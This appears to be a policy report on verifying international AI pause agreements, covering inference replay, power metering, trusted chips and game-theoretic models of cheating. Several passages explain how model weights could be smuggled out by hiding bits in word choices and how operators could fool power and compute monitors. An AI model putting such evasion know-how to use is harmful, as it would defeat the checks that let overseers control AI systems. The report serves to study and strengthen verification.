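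Hardware that can block forbidden work can probably block permitted work too, and no government would want a rival to be able to disable its data centres in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would reduce the danger, but a cautious state might still keep its military AI on other chips.

### Why nobody can prove deletion

If the United States and China banned all training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, both could still use the models they had already trained. Neither would have the hashes needed to check how the other had trained those models, because no chips recorded hashes during that training.

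If a state offered to delete a dangerous model, inspectors could confirm that it had wiped the disks in a data centre, but not that it had destroyed every copy. They could have each disk filled with random numbers and read back to show that nothing else was left on it. The state could still restore the model from a single copy kept offline elsewhere. Shavit acknowledges that people can copy a finished model's weights undetectably, and he leaves the problem outside his scheme.

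His training transcripts make deletion even harder because they include saved copies of the weights. The state would have to destroy these copies to give up the model, but inspectors could then no longer check how it trained the model.

Deleting a model would give more assurance if its weights had never left one closely guarded data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights inside such a site so that inspectors can monitor everything the model does. The weights could still leak through the model's answers if someone who controlled the servers hid a few bits of the file in the choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a thief could steal a one-terabyte model this way in about a day from a busy site. The paper's checks would extend this to more than 200 days. These measures could protect a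 future model, but companies have already put the frontier models of 2026 on many servers.

An agreement on existing models would therefore have to focus on what states do with them. Inspectors may be able to check which model a data centre is running, how much work it does and whether anyone is improving it.

### Which model is running

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and uses a random number to choose one. If the operator records the seed used to generate the random numbers, a trusted server with the same weights can repeat the choices. A different model would soon choose different tokens.

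Even the right model does not match perfectly, because a tiny rounding difference can change which token it picks when two are almost tied. Rinberg and colleagues measure how plausible each mismatch is. They tested their method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, it reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. The paper is inconsistent about false alarms, giving a rate below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, and the difference would matter a great deal at a site that produces millions of answers a day.

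Rinberg and colleagues also report a related experiment in which Karvonen and others could almost always distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself within 300 tokens. A test that sensitive would probably also detect a state replacing its declared model with a more capable one.

The checks take fairly little computing power. A server can process a finished answer all at once, typically three to ten times faster than it could write one, and inspectors need to check only a sample. Cryptographers can prove which model wrote an answer without repeating the work, but for models the size of Llama 2, released by Meta in 2023, the proof takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. At 500 seconds per token, proving a 500-token answer would take almost three days.

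A patient cheat could change a token only when two options were almost equally likely, so that each change looked like a rounding difference. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses this by combining evidence from many answers. If harmless differences affect 2% of answers, inspectors would expect about 200 mismatches in 10,000 answers, and chance would rarely move the total by more than 30 or 40. If they found 300, something would almost certainly be wrong, even though no single answer looked suspicious. The method also limits the total chance of a false alarm, however long monitoring lasts, provided that normal traffic stays similar to the traffic used to set it up.

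AI companies have their own reasons to develop these checks, because they also detect software faults and theft, but the checks would not be enough for a treaty. The trusted server must hold the model's weights and receive users' questions. A military or intelligence agency would be very reluctant to hand these over, even if inspectors received only a pass or a fail. A pass also shows only which model wrote an answer, not whether the answer was put to harmful use.

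### How much work the model does

Replaying answers checks only the answers a state declares. Inspectors can look for undeclared ones by comparing the declared work with the capacity of the chips. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours available each day. If the declared answers needed 200,000, the chips may have been idle for the other 40,000, or they could have kept about 200 more copies running all day of a model that needs 8 chips per copy.

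Every calculation uses energy, so metering a chip's power gives some check on its use, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that this check is much weaker than one might expect. On Nvidia's A100, the energy for one operation varied about 25-fold, depending mainly on the number format. A cheat can run the declared work in an unusually energy-efficient way and use the saved energy for something else. In one test, a chip did hidden work equal to 41% of its full capacity while using no more energy than an honest run.

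In theory, the hidden work could reach 116% of capacity, exceeding 100% because it may use a faster number format than the declared work. If inspectors repeat the declared work on their own chips to see how much energy it needs, the limit falls to 34%. With further assumptions about what the hidden work looks like, it falls to about 6%. But inspectors can only establish these lower limits if they know how fast the monitored chip was running, and they have no practical way to measure that yet. Without that measurement, the limit stays near 100%.

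Nobody has shown that these single-chip results hold for a data centre of 10,000 chips. If they did, 41% would be enough to run about 500 hidden copies of a model that needs 8 chips per copy, and 6% would be enough for about 75. Metering could therefore help enforce a limit on running very large numbers of copies, but it could not rule out a small group of copies attacking a foreign network.

Hiding work is hardest on a busy chip. In the 41% test, the declared work used only about a fifth of the chip's capacity. A fully occupied chip would have had no room for anything else. An agreement could therefore require operators to switch off spare chips or fill them with work that inspectors can repeat.

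### Whether anyone is improving it

A state can improve an existing model with far less compute than it needs to train a new one, which makes the work harder to detect. One common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Of the disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tested, LoRA mixed with ordinary inference was the hardest to detect. The simulated data-centre meter would be little help, because Kimpson and colleagues treated small training and fine-tuning jobs as normal background activity and looked only for one dominant run.

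Some ways of improving a model barely resemble training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and then learns from the attempts that succeed. The attempts are inference, which a state could run openly at one site while updating the weights at another. It could also improve the model without changing the weights, by giving it better tools or instructions.

Replaying inference would help here, because the state eventually has to run the improved model. If its declared data centres switched to new weights, their answers would stop matching those from the version inspectors held. The state could avoid this by running the new version only on undeclared chips, but the supply of those chips would limit how many copies it could run. Inspectors would therefore be more likely to detect wide use of an improved model than the improvement itself.

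### Whose equipment both sides could trust

All of these methods depend on some equipment that both governments trust. China would suspect hidden functions in American chips, as the United States would in Huawei's. Shavit warns that a chipmaker might secretly help a developer by writing firmware that can stop recording.

Researchers disagree about which parts of a monitoring system should have to be trusted. Kimpson and colleagues favour meters outside the chip, because the operator's software cannot alter their readings. Such meters are also more practical for now, since they work with chips that are already installed, whoever made them. But the state under inspection then has to trust that the meter won't be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used a chip's physical emissions to work out a model's structure and weights. Their own probe took ten million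 readings a second, and a government might reasonably see such a device as a spying tool. Taking readings more slowly would reduce that risk, but would also make the meter less useful to inspectors.

A shared data centre for repeating declared work would need trustworthy chips too. The two sides could buy a batch of ordinary chips, let each government take apart a random selection and use the rest. If someone had altered 10% of the batch, a random sample of 30 chips would include at least one altered chip about 96% of the time, but the examiners might not recognise it. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scan of a chip with its official design among the unsolved engineering problems. Scher and Thiergart also raise the possibility of an AI inspector that would examine a rival's secrets and report only its conclusion, but both governments would first have to believe that nobody had tampered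 with the AI.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the methods they examined needed years of research. They estimated that one version of FlexHEG could be designed and tested in less than two years. Manufacturing and installing the devices might take another year, judging by their estimate for a simpler security processor, so a usable system would take perhaps three years from a serious start. Two years later, researchers were still testing the main methods on a handful of chips or in simulations. Baker and colleagues give no date, but they expect that states could get around the technical methods until research has advanced a good deal. Until then, an agreement would have to rely more on whistleblowers, interviews and spies, and on inspectors with generous access to data centres, which Scher and Thiergart think can often make up for missing technology.

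## Draft agreements to pause frontier AI, and how long a pause could hold

Researchers have drafted two detailed plans for holding AI development at an agreed level. A team at MIRI published one in November 2025, and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published the other in July 2026. MIRI's plan would stop development almost at once, while the AI Futures Project's plan would let it continue until AI systems matched the best human experts. Under either plan, the United States and China would keep powerful models during the pause, and each would need to know quickly if the other had secretly resumed work. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how much time they would have to react.

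### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think superintelligence could cause human extinction and that even a 10% chance of this would justify halting development. Development would resume only when researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe, which might take decades.

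The treaty limits the compute used in training because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

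The main limit is below the best models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to register these chips and move them there. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Scher and colleagues admit that groups of fewer than 100 chips could be hard to find.

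Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a group that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. On the same assumptions, someone with an undeclared but legal group of chips would need only about 73 days to break the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training of an older model. They say the threshold might have to fall to eight chips, which would double the time.

The treaty would let people keep using existing models, and data centres could keep running them under supervision. In mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit, and developers had published the weights of many of them, so nobody could have enforced a ban on their use. If the treaty took effect now, Kimi K3 would remain available to anyone who wanted to attack a weakly defended network.

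Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty mainly controls training. If a model could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research simply by running, governments would also have to control what it did, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. In August 2025, eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to need such controls.

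### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* tells the story of Plan A, a course the project recommends to governments but does not predict they will take. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened. According to Gan, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* predicts that 98.5% of existing chips would be traced. The two countries would then move these chips to licensed sites and let each other's auditors in. Researchers estimate that about 20.2 million frontier chips exist today. If 1.5% of those went untraced, that would leave about 300,000 chips, enough for nine simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

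Existing models would matter far more in Plan A than in MIRI's treaty, because the pause would begin only after AI was as capable as top experts. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, said these models would stay in use and multiply during the pause. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. By then neither country could switch off its models without wrecking its economy.

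The plan's authors considered an earlier and longer pause. *Executive summary*, a reader's account of the plan, says they expect an indefinite pause to collapse within years or decades, perhaps when relations between the countries are worse. They also think the longer a pause lasts, the more likely someone is to secretly build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty might fail in these ways but think five years may be too short to solve the safety problem.

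MIRI's treaty would stop development while models were easier to control, but it would rely on verification methods that researchers are still testing. Plan A would allow years to improve those methods, but would require controlling much more capable models. Kokotajlo himself gave Plan A a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and put the risk of catastrophe at about 15% even if it did.

Neither plan has much political support. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out three steps in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Global cooperation is the last, after putting outside evaluators in AI companies and coordinating within the industry. But Trump opposes international rules on AI, and Sullivan says Chinese officials distrust American proposals for restrictions. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project thinks people can delay superintelligence but cannot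 prevent it.

### How long a rival needs to catch up

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries, a leader and a follower. A capability of 0 means that AI can automate the engineering of AI systems, and 1 means that it surpasses human scientists in every field. If F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's, the follower progresses at this rate:

dF_B/dt = a_B × e^(γ_B t) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × max(F − F_B, 0)

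The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research, which starts at a base speed, a_B, and grows at rate γ_B as the follower gets more compute. The ratio φ(F_B)/φ(0) represents the help that better AI gives to research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that doubling the speed of research takes four times the compute, so research capacity doubles every year.

The rest of the equation is diffusion, which is what the follower learns from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap between them, about 10.6% in Gan's main example. It stops once the follower has caught up.

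Diffusion makes a halted leader safer than its lead suggests. If we treat the follower's own research as a constant speed a, and call the starting gap G₀, the time it needs to catch up is:

T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) ÷ δ

Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead, and the follower closes 10% of the gap each month through diffusion and gains another 0.25 points through its own research. The follower is advancing at 1.25 points a month, which puts it 8 months behind. If the leader halts, the follower gains less from diffusion as the gap narrows, so it needs about 16 months to catch up.

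In Gan's main example, the follower is 6 months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the rate of diffusion to fit them. At that rate, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan did not measure that share from data on the United States and China.

### What monitoring has to achieve

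Suppose both countries pause and the follower then secretly resumes work. The leader has to respond before the follower overtakes it, so the response window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. The example assumes restarting takes no time.

Gan gives each country the following payoffs, before the cost of monitoring:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
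|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

These figures value survival at 1 and control over the future at 4, with control split equally if both countries do the same thing. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause and 40% if both race. Pausing costs 0.2 and development costs 0.8:

Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

Both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

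Each country would rather have a joint pause than a race, but without monitoring, each does better by continuing to advance its AI, whether or not its rival pauses. Monitoring removes this incentive by making it likely enough that the rival will discover the cheating and restart its own development. A country that cheats successfully gets a payoff of 3.2, while one that its rival catches in time gets 1.0.

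Let m be the rate at which monitoring would uncover cheating, in findings per month, and w the response window in months. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Honesty pays if:

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ w ≈ 0.383 ÷ w

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But each country gains only 1.5 from a joint pause, so it will not pay more than that to monitor one. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 times m:

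m ≤ 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.0556

The two limits meet at 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or about 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating would outweigh the benefit of the pause, so the countries would not agree to it.

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so 0.0319 findings per month are enough to keep Gan's countries honest, because they would lose a lot if caught. But that rate gives only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, so 68% of any attempts would still succeed. A cautious government might want that figure below 10%, which would require about 0.19 findings per month, more than three times the most either country would pay for.

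### Why the response window shrinks

The gap in capability stays the same while both countries comply, but their compute keeps growing. A country that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with, so it closes the gap in less time.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
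| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so by month 24 they would rather race than maintain the pause. Their preference switches at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months.

If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and cooperation could last until month 31.8. The example stops there because a country that started cheating at that point could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, which they do not have even on the first day.

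Rivals with similar resources have less time. A follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which costs more than the countries would pay in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, they could at least begin a pause.

Goldstein and Salib argued that near-equality should make both countries more willing to stop racing. Gan's result is compatible with this, but it implies that the countries most willing to agree may have the least time to catch each other cheating. If they have equal compute and capability, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. A pause can then work only if a small lead is not decisive. Gan finds that cooperation could last 12.4 months if a decisive lead takes a year to build, but could not begin if one takes six months.

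### Which assumptions matter most

Gan says that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and that the dates depend on the chosen inputs. The window shrinks in every version that starts with one, but the last month in which cooperation works varies widely. The paper also discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive the algebra and write the code.

| Change to the main example | Last month of cooperation |
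|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The leader's chance to cheat also improves as compute grows | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Full-speed progress from 0 to 1 takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

The result is even more sensitive to the risk that a race ends in catastrophe. The payoffs assume a 40% risk, but Gan's simulation of a full-speed race gives 80%. At 80%, a leader that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At a 28% risk, avoiding a race is worth so little that cooperation ends almost immediately.

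Cheating also has to benefit the follower. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches a capability of 1 first after restarting on schedule. The follower therefore gains only if it can use its temporary lead, for example to attack the leader's networks.

Gan also assumes that a secret project's compute grows as fast as everyone else's. Tracking new chips from the factory would prevent this, and the window would then shrink much more slowly. MIRI's treaty would allow a cap on annual chip production, which would also limit how many chips a country could divert from its declared sites. But a secret project might not need many chips. In the main example, the follower's own research matches what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute.

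In the model, the follower learns from the leader gradually, but a spy who copied the leader's weights would close the gap at once and could eliminate the window. Better security against slower leaks would also help. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion adds about three months to the catch-up time, compared with 1.3 months from halving the growth of the follower's research capacity.

Finally, the cost of monitoring covers only the resources spent on it. It leaves out the risk, raised by Coe and Vaynman, that inspectors learn how to attack the country they inspect. If governments counted that risk, they would accept less monitoring and the pause would end sooner.

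Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation holds in Gan's main example. The comparison is rough, because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate engineering and Plan A's begins when AI reaches the level of top experts. But to last that long, Plan A's pause would probably need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in compute or a larger benefit from pausing than Gan assumes.

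### How a pause would end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how earlier weapons and environmental treaties end. They mostly set out how a member can leave, and none defines a point at which it has achieved its purpose and should lapse. Several let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, with three months' notice under New START and the Biological Weapons Convention. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice but no reason.

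Withdrawal clauses can cause disputes. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still do not recognise the withdrawal. But a government may refuse to join a treaty that it cannot leave, particularly when its opinion of AI could change quickly.

Finke judges possible rules for relaxing a pause by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, meaning the limits should loosen only when the danger has really fallen. It is followed by respect for national sovereignty, the ease of checking whether the condition has been met, and success in earlier treaties.

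Conditions for ending a pause that accurately track safety tend to be hard to check. Governments could wait until experts agreed that researchers had made advanced AI safe, but they might disagree about which experts to ask or which risks to count. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether AI is safe. It also gives developers a reason to prepare for the day the limits end. Gan assumes that compute would double every six months during a shorter pause. At that rate, developers would end a five-year pause with about 1,000 times as much compute as they had at the start. Finke would therefore raise the limit in stages.

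Counting AI accidents would be another fairly simple test. But a period with few accidents under the limits would not show that development would be safe without them, and someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an accident deliberately.

Finke recommends an initial pause of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. This would put limits in place before anyone had decided what level of safety is sufficient. It would also give each government considerable power at the end of the fifth year, since a country that wanted to resume could refuse to agree.

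A member could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to match the leaders and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would be free to respond by the time the new one opened. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically catch up.

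A four-month notice period is long compared with some of Gan's response windows. If a follower gave notice two years into the pause and secretly began work that day, it would be less than two months from catching up when the notice expired, so inspections would have to continue throughout the notice period. Scher and colleagues also worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave, so their treaty restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips.

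### Enforcement and countries outside the agreement

Sanctions may be enough to stop a small country from breaking a pause, but they are much less likely to stop the United States or China. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members of the agreement could disrupt the forbidden project. This is close to MAIM, but has the advantage that countries would agree in advance on what counts as a violation. Any unauthorised training run above the limit would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the accuser would not have to prove its rival's intent.

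The United States and China would initially make up the treaty's executive council, which approves special inspections and acts only by consensus. Either country could therefore seemingly block a special inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by leaving each country free to gather its own intelligence.

Plan A relies more on physical access. The critical essay *What Plan A Cannot Verify* describes rivals installing devices in each other's facilities and keeping their newest computers within the other side's reach. Each side could then stop the other quickly, without first finding its data centres, but could also misuse that power in an unrelated crisis.

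A pause also has to cover countries that don't sign. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country might need a couple of years. The treaty would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders but let members keep using chips under supervision, which gives other countries a good reason to join. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but might not be able to sign, so Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one it has for nuclear inspections, which it accepts through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

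### Progress without more compute

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued through a five-year pause, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of the pause would produce a model that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. A limit on compute alone would then allow a great deal of progress.

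The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their employment and observe the riskiest organisations in person. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. They admit that governments could misuse these powers, but argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

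Tracking people becomes less useful once AI can do the research. Under Plan A, many expert-level models would be working throughout the pause, and any of them could look for better training methods if someone asked. It is much easier for inspectors to check which model is running than what it is working on. This is probably the strongest reason to stop as early as MIRI wants, if governments can agree to it.

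A secret project might also win through a completely new design that needs little compute. In a discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan replied that such leaps seem to be rare. Even if they are, one would be enough, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges great uncertainty about secret projects.

Someone could also try to train a model on ordinary computers, which inspectors don't count. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that the largest successful training run spread across separate locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. It cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, far too many to use secretly. But if training became three times more efficient each year, the same model would need only 0.2 to 0.4% of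 them after three years.
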